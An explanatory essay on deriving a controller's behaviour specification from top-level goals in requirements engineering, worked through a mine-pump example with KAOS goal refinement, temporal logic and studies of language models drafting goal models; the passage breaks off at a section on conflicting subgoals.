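# Deriving an agent's behaviour specification from its top-level goals

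## What has to be derived from what

A behaviour specification defines which outputs an agent must or may produce after each history of inputs. A programmer can build an agent from it, but the people who want the agent usually start with a top-level goal, a condition they want to hold in the world, such as that no two trains collide or that nobody drowns in a mine. The designer derives the specification from this goal, using as premises their beliefs about the world and about what the agent can sense and do.

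Several fields work on this derivation. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, defines precisely when the derivation is finished. Situated-automata theory, an approach to robot design dating from the 1980s, turns goals into circuits. Planning and reactive synthesis automate much of the derivation. In synthesis, an algorithm constructs a program that satisfies a logical formula about inputs and outputs. Because these fields use different terms, "agent" here means the system being designed, which requirements engineers often call the machine, and "environment" means everything the agent senses or affects, including people and other machines.

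### A pump in a mine

Take a mine into which water seeps. The water collects in a pit at the lowest point, and a pump can lift it out. The figures are inventions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy:

- Water enters at up to 10 cubic metres a minute.
- The pump, while it runs, removes 15 cubic metres a minute.
- Between the high-water mark and the level at which the mine counts as flooded there is room for 30 cubic metres.
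- The pump obeys a command within 1 minute.
- The pump must not run while the methane in the air is at a critical level, since a spark could set it off.

The agent is the controller. Its inputs are a high-water signal, which is on when the water is at or above the mark, and a methane signal, which is on when the methane is critical. Its outputs are a command that switches the pump on or off and a command that switches an alarm on or off. The top-level goal is that no miner is in a flooded mine.

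So the controller has two bits coming in and two going out, and none of the four is about a miner.

### Two automata in a loop

Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1990), in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, model this kind of situation as two interacting automata, the agent and its environment. An automaton, or state machine, is always in one of a number of states and moves to the next according to its input. Here, each automaton receives signals from the other as input. The designer builds only the agent, and must build it so that the environment goes through the states the designer wants.

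If time runs in ticks, one turn of the loop at tick t looks like this:

- input: s(t) = sense(w(t))
- agent's state: i(t) = update(i(t−1), s(t))
- output: o(t) = act(i(t))
- environment's next state: w(t+1) is one of the states in next(w(t), o(t))

Here w is the state of the environment (the amounts of water and methane, whether the pump is turning, and where the miners are), s is the pair of input signals, o is the pair of outputs, and i is the contents of the agent's memory. Kaelbling and Rosenschein call the update function and the initial state together the agent's perception component, and they call the output mapping (act, in the lines above) its action component.

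The last line gives a set of possible next states because the designer knows only that the inflow is between 0 and 10 cubic metres a minute. Goodwin (1993), in *Formalizing Properties of Agents*, adds that the environment may also contain other agents with free will. He treats them as part of the environment and their choices as non-determinism. Miners are an example of such agents. Because of this uncertainty, a goal has to hold on every run of the loop that the designer's beliefs allow.

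Cut the environment out of the loop and what remains of the agent is its input-output behaviour, a function f from input histories to outputs:

f(s(1), s(2), …, s(t)) = o(t)

The function has to take the whole history, not just the latest input. Suppose the alarm should keep sounding for two ticks after the methane signal stops. The correct output for the input "water low, methane fine" then depends on what came before it. An agent can produce the correct output by storing a little of the past in i, and two agents with quite different memories can have the same f.

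A behaviour specification can allow several outputs after a given history, and any agent whose f produces only allowed outputs satisfies it. Specifications are written as rules because a table would be too long. Even the pump controller, with four possible inputs per tick, has 1,048,576 input histories of length ten.

Goodwin judges success only by observable behaviour, and he openly accepts that leaving out the agent's internals limits which tasks he can specify. A task such as "go outside and find out whether it is raining" is excluded, because an agent can get wet without anyone knowing what it has concluded. He replaces it with the observable task of opening the umbrella if it is raining.

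The boundary between the agent and its environment is also a choice. Goodwin asks the reader to imagine sitting inside the agent at a control panel, where patterns of lights are the only information from outside and combinations of buttons are the only way to act. The person at the panel is the controller, and Goodwin counts the sensors and motors beyond the panel as part of the agent too. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) uses a lift's control system as the running example and puts the motor, the winding gear and the buttons in the environment. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* allows both at different stages. The machine may include its devices early on, and the designer can later narrow it to the software.

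For the mine I'd say the narrow boundary is the useful one, but the reason deserves spelling out.

If the pump and the sensors are outside the agent, the designer has to write down "the pump obeys a command within 1 minute" as a belief about the environment, and can get it wrong. The delay would be easy to overlook if the pump were treated as part of the agent. Goodwin gives the example of a command to an arm motor, which has a different effect if the fuse has burnt out.

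### Why the goal is not yet a specification

The goal is a condition on the sequence of environment states w, while a behaviour specification is a condition on the sequence of inputs s and outputs o. Rewording one cannot produce the other, because they constrain different sequences.

Jackson describes the gap in terms of what the machine and its environment have in common. He calls the events and states that belong to both shared phenomena. For example, when the lift's controller turns the motor on, that is one event in both the controller and the motor switch. Other events and states are private to the environment, such as a passenger giving up and walking away from the lift. Shared phenomena also differ in which side controls them. The controller determines when the motor turns on, and the environment determines when a floor sensor comes on. In the mine, the four signals are shared, but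 nearly everything the goal concerns is private: the miners, the flood, and the water at any level other than the mark.

Jackson argues that an agent can secure something it has no part in because the environment has given properties, chains of cause and constraint that carry the effects of the agent's outputs to distant places and bring information back. His lift example shows how exact these properties have to be. If the motor is on with its polarity set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. The sensor at a floor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inches above it. If the motor goes off while the car is rising, the car travels a further 8 inches and halts. So the controller, which has no direct access to the car's position, sets the polarity upwards, switches the motor on, waits for the sensor and switches the motor off. If it reacts at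 once, the car stops 0.25 inches below the floor.

Sometimes a requirement can't be linked to the signals that the controller shares with its environment. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. This requirement is easy to formalise, but no controller can meet it with conventional lift equipment, because the shared signals don't distinguish one passenger from another. The customer has to change the environment or give up the requirement.

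Shared vocabulary isn't enough either. "The high-water signal never stays on for more than ten minutes" mentions nothing but an input, yet the environment controls that input, and an agent can affect it only through pump and water. "Switch the pump on one minute before the high-water signal comes on" mentions an output the agent does control, but depends on the future. Jackson rules out both. He requires that a specification be reducible to rules of two forms: whenever c is true, cause e within time t; and whenever c is true, do not permit e. The condition c must depend only on the past history of shared phenomena, and e must be something the machine controls. These rules are constraints on the function f above, with a clock added. (What to do with a goal that fails the test is a matter of fitting it to the agent's capabilities.)

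### When the derivation is finished

Jackson and Pamela Zave gave the condition for success in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). In the letters that *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) and much of the later literature use for it, the condition is

K, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, here the top-level goal, and S is the specification. K is the domain knowledge, meaning the designer's beliefs about the environment. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from K and S.

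The three differ in grammatical mood, and it is important to keep the moods separate. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary based on the 1997 paper, defines an indicative statement as one that describes the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it. An optative statement describes the environment as people would like it to be because of the machine. K is indicative, while R and S are optative. In her own account of the paper, Zave calls the environment the only thing that matters to requirements. Even a specification is an optative statement about the environment, restricted to its interface with the agent.

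Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a controller that releases a car's handbrake. The requirement is that if the motor's speed is physically rising, the handbrake is released. The specification is that if the variable *motor.Regime* is "up", the variable *handBrakeCtrl* is "off". Two beliefs connect them: *motor.Regime* is "up" exactly when the motor's speed is rising, and *handBrakeCtrl* is "off" exactly when the handbrake is released. Replacing the variables in the specification with the corresponding physical facts gives the requirement. The proof needs only one direction of each belief. The sensor must detect every rise in motor speed, and the handbrake must release whenever *handBrakeCtrl* is "off". The proof would still hold if the sensor gave false alarms, even though a false alarm could release the handbrake of a car parked on a hill.

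Jackson says R must follow from K and S, rather than just "if K and S then R", because the plain conditional would be one more assertion about the environment, and it could be true for reasons nobody had written down. Suppose the mine has an old drain that keeps it dry whatever the pump does. Then "if the controller behaves like this, the mine doesn't flood" is true, but the designer has shown nothing about the controller. To derive R from K and S, the designer has to put every fact the argument uses into K, where somebody can check it.

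K and S must also be consistent with each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) considers what happens when each part of the problem is removed. Without the consistency condition, every inconsistent specification becomes a solution. Without R, any specification consistent with K is a solution, whether or not it achieves what anyone wanted. Without K, the specification would have to imply the goal by itself, and a specification that describes only two input bits and two output bits cannot imply a goal about miners.

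Consistency by itself is a weak check. Suppose the designer puts into K that the pump command and the alarm command are never both on, perhaps because the two share a fuse, and then specifies that the controller turns both on whenever the high-water signal is on. These statements are consistent, but together they imply that the high-water signal never comes on, and hence that the mine never floods. The proof is valid but worthless, because the assertion about the commands doesn't belong in K. Jackson admits only assertions that are true regardless of the machine's behaviour, and the controller alone determines whether both commands are on.

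Once the entailment holds, it matters a good deal which part turns out to be false:

- If K is false and S true, the agent does everything its specification demands and the goal may fail anyway, for instance because a water sensor has stuck. S is then a promise about signals and no longer a reason to expect anything about miners.
- If S is false and K true, the designer's picture of the mine was right and the agent does not live up to it. Jackson puts the accidents with the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine in this class, as fairly straightforward programming errors.
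- If R is false, at least one of K and S is false too.
- If R is true, nothing follows about K or S. A mine can stay dry in a dry year.

This division also determines who is responsible for each part. Mining experts can check K without reading a program, and programmers don't need to be mining experts to satisfy S.

*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* treats R as the problem and the pair (K, S) as its solution, so the engineer has to find K as well as S rather than take K as given. On this view, requirements engineering is complete once the engineer has found one suitable pair. But there may be many, and, as *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps* (2011) points out, the condition K, S ⊢ R gives no way to compare them. If miners leave when the alarm sounds and stay out until it stops, a controller that sounds the alarm day and night keeps the mine empty and meets the goal. The condition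 does not rank this controller below one that lets people work. A designer who objects has another goal and should add it to R.

### Goals of achievement and of maintenance

The pump's goal is that something never happens, whereas a lift passenger wants something to happen. Van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001) sorts goals by this kind of difference. An "achieve" goal requires a property to hold at some future time, and a "cease" goal requires it to stop holding at some future time. A "maintain" goal requires a property to hold at every future time unless some other stated property lifts the requirement, and an "avoid" goal requires that it never hold in the future.

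Temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with operators for time, makes these exact. van Lamsweerde and Letier (2003), in *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, use two main operators: ◊P means that P holds in some future state, and □P that P holds in all future states. With them the common forms are:

- Achieve: □(C → ◊P). Whenever C holds, P will hold sooner or later. Example: whenever someone presses the button at a floor, the lift comes to that floor.
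- Maintain: □(C → P). At every moment at which C holds, P holds as well.
- Avoid: □(C → ¬P). At every moment at which C holds, P does not.

The mine has two "avoid" goals. The first is □¬(flooded ∧ miner inside), which omits C because the goal applies at all times. The second is □(methane critical → ¬pump running).

No finite record of a run can show that an achieve goal with no deadline has been broken, because a lift that has not come after an hour may still come. A maintenance goal, by contrast, breaks at a definite moment. Customers generally want a time limit, as in Jackson's example of a requirement that if a passenger presses the open-doors button while the lift stands at a floor, the doors should begin to open within 0.5 seconds. Goodwin also lists tasks with deadlines alongside tasks of achievement and maintenance.

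Kaelbling and Rosenschein use nearly the same pair, written ach(p) and maint(p), plus a third primitive, do(a), which is the goal of performing the action a now. They treat achievement and maintenance as duals, in that not having to achieve p is the same as maintaining not-p, just as ¬◊p is equivalent to □¬p. But their explanations in words are weaker than the formulas. Under maint(p) the agent should strive to keep p true for as long as it can, and under ach(p) it should try to make p true as soon as possible. An agent that strives but is overwhelmed by a burst river has arguably fulfilled maint(p), though it has not satisfied □p. In the strict form, all the excuses have to go into K as beliefs about how bad things can get, which is where the figure of 10 cubic metres a minute comes from.

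Some goals don't fit either form. Van Lamsweerde separates out "soft" goals, which have no clear-cut test of satisfaction, and uses them to choose between alternatives. Goodwin replaces the yes-or-no verdict on success with a numerical utility for the outcome. The condition K, S ⊢ R can't express degrees of success because it either holds or doesn't.

### Goals fixed in advance and goals that change

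All the goals so far are the designer's. Kaelbling and Rosenschein address whether the agent itself has goals by dividing goals into static and dynamic ones. A static goal is a statement that the designer builds the agent's behaviour to make true. They call it "nothing more than a specification" and consider it somewhat superfluous to attribute it to the agent, though doing so may help the designer think. They use "specification" more loosely than Jackson does, since it would cover any condition the behaviour is supposed to bring about, including conditions about the miners. On their account, "no miner is in a flooded mine" is a static goal. It guides the designer's work, but the finished controller need not represent it.

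Dynamic goals change while the agent runs. A delivery robot may have the goal of reaching room 12 now and room 30 after lunch. To say what it means for a piece of machinery to have such a goal, Kaelbling and Rosenschein start from information. A variable x in the agent carries the information that p if p is true in every possible state of the world in which x has its present value. They then fix one top-level goal, which they call N, for Nirvana, and define:

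x has the goal p if x carries the information that p implies N.

The robot's variable has the goal "the robot is in room 12" if the variable has its present value only in situations where being in room 12 would bring about N. This definition does not require the robot to desire anything. Because a falsehood implies everything, "false" is always among the agent's goals, but only the non-trivial goals are of interest.

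Dynamic goals make no new behaviour possible. Let i be the agent's information and g₀ its static goals. A designer may split the action component into one part that extracts the current goals from i and g₀, and another part f′ that acts on those goals and on i. The result is

f(i) = f′(extract(i, g₀), i)

and the left-hand side doesn't mention goals at all. The split is there to make the designer's job easier. It becomes more than a convenience when the agent has to do some of the reasoning at run time.

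### Facts of nature and expectations of other agents

So far, K has been a single set of beliefs, as it is for Zave and Jackson. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) reports that they count assumptions as part of descriptive domain knowledge, whereas van Lamsweerde treats assumptions as generally prescriptive, meaning that they state what other components of the environment ought to do.

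In the handbrake paper, van Lamsweerde separates three things that a designer may take for granted. A domain property holds because of natural law or physical constraint. A domain hypothesis is also descriptive but need not always hold. He gives the example that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°. An expectation prescribes the behaviour of something the machine cannot control, for example that drivers press the accelerator if they want to start. He therefore splits K into assumptions and domain properties, and the condition for success is that these and the specification together entail the requirement.

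The logic of the proof is the same whether a belief is a physical law or an expectation, but a designer can't change a physical law. An expectation is a goal that somebody or something else has to meet, and van Lamsweerde notes that it may need to be enforced, for example through written procedures for people to follow. In a nuclear power plant example from van Lamsweerde and Letier, safety-injection software sends a signal when the coolant pressure is low, except during normal start-up and cool-down. The software can't tell when those phases occur, so van Lamsweerde and Letier make a human operator responsible for pressing a "block" button when, and only when, the plant enters one of them. The proof that the system meets its goals then depends on the operator as much as on the program.

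The beliefs about the mine are sorted in this way below. The classification is a judgement, particularly for the devices, about which van Lamsweerde also states expectations.

| Belief | Kind | What the designer can do about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The volume of water changes by what flows in minus what the pump removes | Domain property | Nothing |
| Inflow never exceeds 10 cubic metres a minute | Domain hypothesis | Measure it, and allow a margin |
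| There is room for 30 cubic metres between the mark and flood level | Domain hypothesis | Survey the mine, and again after a rockfall |
| Each signal is on exactly when its condition holds | Expectation of the sensors | Test them, or install spares |
| The pump obeys within 1 minute and removes 15 cubic metres a minute | Expectation of the pump | Buy a suitable one and maintain it |
| Miners leave when the alarm sounds, and stay out until it stops | Expectation of people | Set rules and hold drills |

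The table omits the ban on running the pump in critical methane because the ban is a goal. It is easy to include by mistake, since "the pump does not run in critical methane" sounds like a description of a well-run mine. If K included that sentence as an assumption, a designer could prove the goal merely by restating the assumption, even for a controller that ignores the methane signal and would run the pump in critical methane.

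## Reducing a goal to subgoals

Once the designer has written down the goal and the beliefs, they look for conditions that would guarantee the goal and are easier to bring about. For example, they might replace "the mine never floods" with "the pump starts in time". This inference fails if the new conditions don't guarantee the goal, or if they guarantee it only because they can't all be true.

### The inference that licenses a subgoal

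Kaelbling and Rosenschein give the shortest form of the inference. They write K(x, p) for "the variable x carries the information that p", in the sense defined earlier. They then define having the goal p, written G(x, p), as K(x, p → N), where N is the fixed top-level goal.

(The operator K(x, p) is different from the plain K that stands for the designer's beliefs.)

Information is closed under deduction. If x carries the information that p implies q, and also the information that p, then it carries the information that q:

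K(x, p → q) → (K(x, p) → K(x, q))

The corresponding rule for goals runs backwards, from q to p:

K(x, p → q) → (G(x, q) → G(x, p))

By the subgoaling axiom, if q is a goal and the agent has the information that p implies q, the agent may also adopt p as a goal. To prove this, suppose K(x, p → q) and G(x, q), which is K(x, q → N) by definition. In every situation where x has its present value, p → q and q → N are both true, so p → N is true. Therefore K(x, p → N) holds, which is G(x, p) by definition.

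Suppose q is "the mine stays dry tonight" and p is "the pump runs all night". If x has its present value only when the hose is sound and the water is low, then p implies q whenever x has that value, and p is a legitimate subgoal. If x could have the same value with a burst hose, the pump could run all night and the mine still flood. K(x, p → q) is then false, and the axiom does not justify adopting p.

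A designer who works from a static goal makes the same inference before the agent exists, using their own beliefs in place of the information in x and the top-level goal in place of N.

Oddly, a contradiction always counts as a goal, and so do some ordinary-looking propositions. If x carries the information that p is false, then p → N is true in every situation compatible with x, so p counts as a goal. For example, the designer believes that only the pump removes water, which rules out "the water goes down tonight with the pump standing still". That proposition therefore counts as a way to keep the mine dry.

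The axiom also allows subgoals padded with irrelevant conditions. If "the pump runs all night" is a goal, so is "the pump runs all night and somebody paints the lamps green", because the longer condition implies the shorter one. Requirements engineers have tests that exclude both impossible and padded subgoals.

### Commitment as a loss of alternatives

A goal usually has several sufficient conditions, and an agent can't act on all of them. Kaelbling and Rosenschein describe choosing among them as a kind of forgetting.

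They imagine a hungry agent with a sandwich in the right-hand drawer and an apple in the left-hand one. A variable a inside the agent carries all of this information, so opening either drawer is a goal of a. The agent then computes a second variable, b, from a, using a function that gives the same result whether or not there is an apple. In some of the situations compatible with b's value, the left-hand drawer is empty, so opening it doesn't lead to food. Opening the right-hand drawer leads to food in every situation compatible with b's value. Opening the right-hand drawer is therefore a goal of b, but opening the left-hand one isn't.

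For Kaelbling and Rosenschein, saying that b has lost the information about the apple is the same as saying that b has committed to the sandwich. Any function that maps different inputs to the same output discards information, so a computation that reduces rich information to a few output bits has to commit somewhere along the way.

The drawback is that if the sandwich is gone, nothing in subgoal b directs the agent to the other drawer, so it would have to go back to goal a. Similarly, if designers write down only the subgoal they chose, whoever revises the design later has to rediscover the alternatives.

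### Asking how and why

KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied") is a method of goal-oriented requirements engineering that records alternative ways of reducing a goal to subgoals. Its main product is a graph of goals. In *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, van Lamsweerde writes that the designer extends the graph downwards by asking how a goal could be achieved, and upwards by asking why somebody wants it.

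The graph has two kinds of branching, which KAOS borrows from problem-reduction methods in artificial intelligence. An AND-refinement links a goal to a set of subgoals that together satisfy it. An OR-refinement links a goal to several such sets, any one of which is enough.

Van Lamsweerde's usual example is a railway. The goal of safe transport has an AND-refinement because it requires several subgoals together, including that trains don't collide and that the doors stay closed while a train is moving. The goal of preventing collisions has an OR-refinement because there are two ways to achieve it. The railway can divide the track into blocks and never allow two trains on the same block, or it can keep every train at least its worst-case stopping distance from the one ahead. These options lead to different signalling systems.

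Engineers use "why" and "how" questions together. An engineer can start with the existing rule about blocks, ask why it is there, and arrive at the goal of avoiding collisions. Asking how else to avoid collisions then leads to the stopping distance. For this reason, van Lamsweerde calls it a common misunderstanding that goal-oriented methods are top-down. Engineers also find many goals by listing the present system's faults and negating them, or by searching documents and interview transcripts for words that express intentions. He also finds that higher-level goals tend to last longer. The old system and its replacement often share these goals and differ only in which OR-branch they take, so one graph can represent both.

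An OR-refinement is easy to confuse with an AND-refinement by cases. Van Lamsweerde illustrates the difference with a library that wants to satisfy requests for books. If a copy is available, the reader borrows it. If none is available, one should be due back soon. The library needs both subgoals because each covers a case the other doesn't, and a designer who mistook them for alternatives would leave one case unhandled. Logically, "if case 1 or case 2, then X" is equivalent to "if case 1, then X, and if case 2, then X". An OR-refinement applies when the library wants extensive coverage and may either buy more printed books or provide electronic ones. These are alternative designs, so it needs only one of them.

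### Three tests of a refinement

In KAOS, a set of subgoals G₁, …, Gₙ correctly refines a goal G if it passes three tests. Dom stands for the descriptive part of the designer's beliefs, and ⊨ can be read as "imply".

- Completeness: G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom ⊨ G. The subgoals and the beliefs together imply the goal.
- Consistency: G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom ⊭ false. The subgoals and the beliefs can all be true together.
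- Minimality: if any one subgoal is removed, the rest and Dom no longer imply G.

Expectations, such as that the pump obeys its commands, don't belong to Dom here. They appear in the graph as subgoals.

Completeness is the same condition as the subgoaling axiom, with Dom as the information. Consistency rules out a case where the water goes down while the pump is not running. Minimality rules out the green lamps, provided that the designer has listed them as a separate subgoal. Minimality is also violated if the methane ban is mistakenly listed among the beliefs, because Dom alone would then imply the methane goal and every proposed subgoal would be unnecessary.

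A subgoal can pass all three tests and still be far too strong. "The pump runs day and night" implies that the mine never floods, contradicts nothing in Dom, and is used alone, so no other subgoal could be superfluous. Yet it wastes power and conflicts with the methane goal. The tests compare subgoals with one parent goal and do not measure how much freedom the subgoals leave for other goals.

The tests can't be applied unchanged to soft goals. A designer can only say that a subgoal contributes positively or negatively to the parent goal, and that the subgoals should achieve the parent goal within acceptable limits.

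For goals written in temporal logic, a machine can do much of the checking. A theorem prover can establish completeness, but van Lamsweerde considers this heavyweight because it needs an expert, and a failed proof gives the expert no real clue why it failed. The alternative is to search for a counterexample, a sequence of states in which the subgoals and Dom hold but the goal doesn't. The FAUST tool does this with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The user first fixes which trains and blocks to consider and how long a sequence may be. Because of these bounds, the search can reveal a mistake but can't prove there is none.

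### Milestones and cases

Some refinements recur so often that it is useful to prove them once and reuse them. *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration* (Darimont and van Lamsweerde, 1996) presents such refinements as patterns. Each pattern is a small refinement with letters in place of actual conditions. A designer who substitutes conditions for the letters gets a correct refinement without a new proof.

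Below, P ⇒ Q abbreviates □(P → Q). The parent goal in both patterns is the achieve goal C ⇒ ◊T.

The milestone pattern introduces an intermediate condition M:

- C ⇒ ◊M
- M ⇒ ◊T

Whenever C holds, M follows at some point, and T follows M. If the subgoals have deadlines, the deadlines add up. If M comes within 1 minute of C, and T within 1 minute of M, then T comes within 2 minutes of C.

The case pattern is for a target that can be reached only while some condition D holds. It has three subgoals:

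- C ⇒ ◊D
- C ∧ D ⇒ ◊T
- C ⇒ C W T

The formula C W T, read "C unless T", means that C continues to hold unless T becomes true. In the railway example, C is "the train is on this block", D is "the signal shows go", and T is "the train is on the next block". So the signal must eventually show go, a train must move on if the signal shows go, and a train must stay on its block until it moves to the next.

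The proof needs the last of these, although it looks pedantic and an engineer might well leave it out. The proof starts from an arbitrary moment at which C holds.

1. By C ⇒ C W T, either C goes on holding until T comes, or T never comes and C holds for ever. In short: ◊T ∨ □C.
2. By C ⇒ ◊D, D holds at some point. Hence either ◊T, or ◊D ∧ □C.
3. In the latter case C holds at every moment, including the one at which D does. So at some moment both hold: ◊(C ∧ D).
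4. By C ∧ D ⇒ ◊T, T comes at or after that moment: ◊◊T, which is the same as ◊T.
5. So ◊T holds in either case.

Without C ⇒ C W T, step 3 would fail, because C might stop holding before D begins. FAUST reports this failure when the engineer supplies only the other two subgoals. In its counterexample, the train goes back to the previous block before the signal changes. Comparing the incomplete refinement with the pattern reveals the same gap without a search, because the refinement lacks one of the pattern's subgoals.

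Patterns can also suggest refinements. When a designer has the parent goal and one subgoal, a tool can look up every pattern that fits them and list the ways to complete the refinement. The designer still has to choose among these, and van Lamsweerde recommends comparing them by how well they serve soft goals such as cost.

### Drafts by language models

A catalogue contains only the refinements people have added to it. Language models can propose goals and the links between them from ordinary prose. Recent studies have measured how good these proposals are.

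In *Generative Goal Modeling*, Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025) used 34 transcripts of graduate students interviewing other students about web applications, such as those for email or travel planning. The interviewers listed the goals they had heard. Sharfuddin and Breaux then had GPT-4o list goals from the same transcripts, a few turns at a time, and write the goal graph as Python code. GPT-4o's list covered 173 of the interviewers' goals, missed 76, and included 30 that the interviewers had overlooked. The paper reports that GPT-4o matched 62.0 per cent of the interviewers' goals, but on these counts that figure is the share of all 279 distinct goals from both sides. The share of the interviewers' own goals is 69 per cent.

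To assess the links, the researchers sampled 550 pairs of goals from the graphs for 15 transcripts, including pairs that GPT-4o had linked as parent and subgoal and pairs it had left unlinked. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 72.2 per cent of the pairs. Labelling every pair as parent and subgoal would have scored 56 per cent. GPT-4o wrongly linked "Book flights early for better prices" and "Make sure flight details work for the schedule", which are complementary goals. In other cases, it made the broader goal the subgoal.

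The labels were hard to agree on. On the first 50 pairs, the two authors reached a kappa of 0.288 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). After they wrote down four rules, it rose to 0.711, and one author labelled the rest alone. Under one of the rules, a goal refines another if the other describes the activity in broader terms, which is much weaker than implication. "Receive frequent notifications about rain in real time" counts as a refinement of "Provide timely and accurate weather information", although rain alerts don't secure accurate information about wind or temperature. The study also excluded AND-refinements. The authors postponed writing the goals in the form that KAOS uses, so no solver could have checked them.

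The later figures have similar limits. *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2026) reuses Sharfuddin and Breaux's method. Its first author checked 15 generated goal models by hand and judged 82 per cent of the refinements accurate. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Goal Extraction in Requirements Engineering* (2026), Arnaudo, Coppola and colleagues had GPT-4 derive goals from software documentation and Llama 3.3 70B score the results. If the score was below 8.5 out of 10, GPT-4 received Llama's criticism and tried again, for at most three rounds. The system reached 61 per cent accuracy on low-level goals. Arnaudo and colleagues recommend using it to speed up manual work rather than replace it.

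None of these percentages measures whether a set of subgoals implies its parent goal. The student interviewers are also not a substitute for experts, since some may have been eliciting requirements for the first time. Jambo, Mendonça and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 papers in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering: An Updated Systematic Mapping Study (2021–2025)* and listed the lack of frameworks for validating AI-generated goal models among the field's gaps. Models newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4o may well do better. For now, a designer can reasonably treat an AI-drafted refinement like a colleague's suggestion and put it through the three tests.

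### Working backwards from a flood

The patterns don't supply numbers, so a designer who has decided that the pump must start in time still has to work out what "in time" means. Regression, which reasons backwards through an action, is useful for this.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein write q = regress(a, p) if, whenever q holds and the agent performs action a, p holds as a result. In general the function returns the weakest such q, which is implied by every other condition that guarantees the same result. If the environment may respond to the action in several ways, a state w satisfies regress(a, p) only if every state in next(w, a) satisfies p.

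Let v be the amount of water above the high-water mark, in cubic metres, with negative values for water below the mark. The mine counts as flooded when v reaches 30. Let the action be to leave the pump idle for one minute, during which v can rise by as much as 10. Then:

- regress(idle, v < 30) is v < 20
- regress(idle, v < 20) is v < 10
- regress(idle, v < 10) is v < 0

The condition v < 5 would also guarantee that v stays below 20 for the next minute, but it isn't the weakest condition that does. A designer who used it would rule out other states from which v is also guaranteed to stay below 20 for that minute.

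When the water reaches the mark, v is 0. This satisfies v < 10, so the mine can survive two idle minutes. It doesn't satisfy v < 0, so a third idle minute could flood it.

Now let the action be to run the pump for one minute. The pump removes 15 cubic metres while at most 10 come in, so v falls by at least 5, and regress(run, v < 30) is v < 35. Every state in which the mine isn't already flooded satisfies this, so a running pump can keep the mine from flooding.

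### The pump's first refinement

The top-level goal is that no miner is in a flooded mine. An OR-refinement splits this goal into two alternatives: the mine never floods, or it is empty before it floods.

"The mine is empty before it floods" nearly restates the top-level goal, "no miner is in a flooded mine". This alternative adds something only when the designer works out how to empty the mine in time. The alarm has to sound early enough for everyone to leave, but the beliefs collected so far don't include how long the miners take. With the pump idle and the inflow at its maximum, the mine floods 3 minutes after the water reaches the mark. If the alarm sounds at the mark, the miners must all be out in less than 3 minutes. Somebody has to time them before the designer can rely on this alternative.

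"The mine never floods" has an AND-refinement into three subgoals:

- *Start*: whenever the water reaches the mark, the pump is running within 2 minutes.
- *Keep running*: once the pump is running, it goes on running until the water is below the mark.
- *Rate*: while it runs, the pump removes 15 cubic metres a minute.

In the 2 minutes before the pump starts, at most 20 cubic metres of water flow in, and there is room for 30. Once it starts, the volume falls by at least 5 cubic metres a minute until the water is below the mark, so the refinement seems complete. It is also minimal, because without *Start* the pump might never run, without *Keep running* it might stop after a second, and without *Rate* it might turn but move no water. The subgoals and the beliefs don't contradict one another.

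But a search would find a counterexample. Suppose the controller goes into service when the water is already 25 cubic metres above the mark. The pump starts within 2 minutes, as it should, but by then the mine may have been flooded for a minute and a half. The argument depends on the water starting below the mark, which is not among the beliefs. The designer has to add this to the beliefs and have someone check that it is true before switching the controller on.

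*Start* is still about the pump, and the controller only sends commands. The milestone pattern closes the gap, with the command as the milestone:

- *Command*: whenever the water reaches the mark, the command is on within 1 minute.
- *Response*: whenever the command is on, the pump is running within 1 minute.

The deadlines add up to the 2 minutes that *Start* allows. *Response* is the expectation that the pump will obey the command. The designer can't shorten its deadline without buying a different pump, so the controller gets the remaining 1 minute. *Keep running* splits in the same way into the subgoals that the command stays on until the water is below the mark and that the pump doesn't stop while the command is on.

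Any time under 3 minutes would have prevented the flood, so the figure of 2 minutes was a choice. A designer who allowed 2.5 minutes would give the controller 90 seconds instead of 60, but allowing only 2 leaves 10 cubic metres of room in case one of the beliefs is slightly wrong.

### Where refinement stops

In KAOS, refinement ends when each remaining subgoal can be assigned to a single party, which may be the software, a device or a person. A subgoal assigned to the software is a requirement, and one assigned to anyone or anything else is an expectation. In van Lamsweerde's train example, it is a requirement that the controller keep the doors closed while the measured speed is above zero, and an expectation that passengers get off when the doors open at their destination.

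"The mine never floods" is too coarse by this standard, because achieving it requires both a controller and a pump. *Response* and *Rate* need only the pump. *Command* seems to need only the controller, but whether the controller can achieve it depends on what the controller can sense and set.

The designer also stops asking why a goal matters at some point, which van Lamsweerde sets where the parts of the system can no longer secure the goal by themselves. For example, nobody should be in a flooded mine because miners drown. Asking how else to prevent drowning reveals an option missing from the graph, which is to work the mine by remote control and send nobody down. Asking why nobody should drown may lead to the company's wish that its miners live to old age, which no combination of controller, pump and miners can guarantee.

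If we consider only flooding, we can stop reducing the goal at *Command*. But *Command* requires the command to be on within a minute of the water reaching the mark, regardless of the methane signal.

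## Checking whether the subgoals get in each other's way

When the water is at the mark and the methane is critical, *Command* requires the controller to switch the pump on, while the methane goal forbids running it. The designer knows how to meet each goal alone, but needs a single behaviour that meets both. The tests of completeness, consistency and minimality don't show whether such a behaviour exists, because they compare subgoals only with their own parent goal, and these two goals have different parents.

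### Both at some time or both at once

A robot that opens a window in the morning and shuts it at night achieves both "the window is open" and "the window is shut", but it can't achieve "the window is open and shut". In temporal logic, ◊a ∧ ◊b doesn't imply ◊(a ∧ b), because ◊(a ∧ b) requires both conditions to hold at the same moment.

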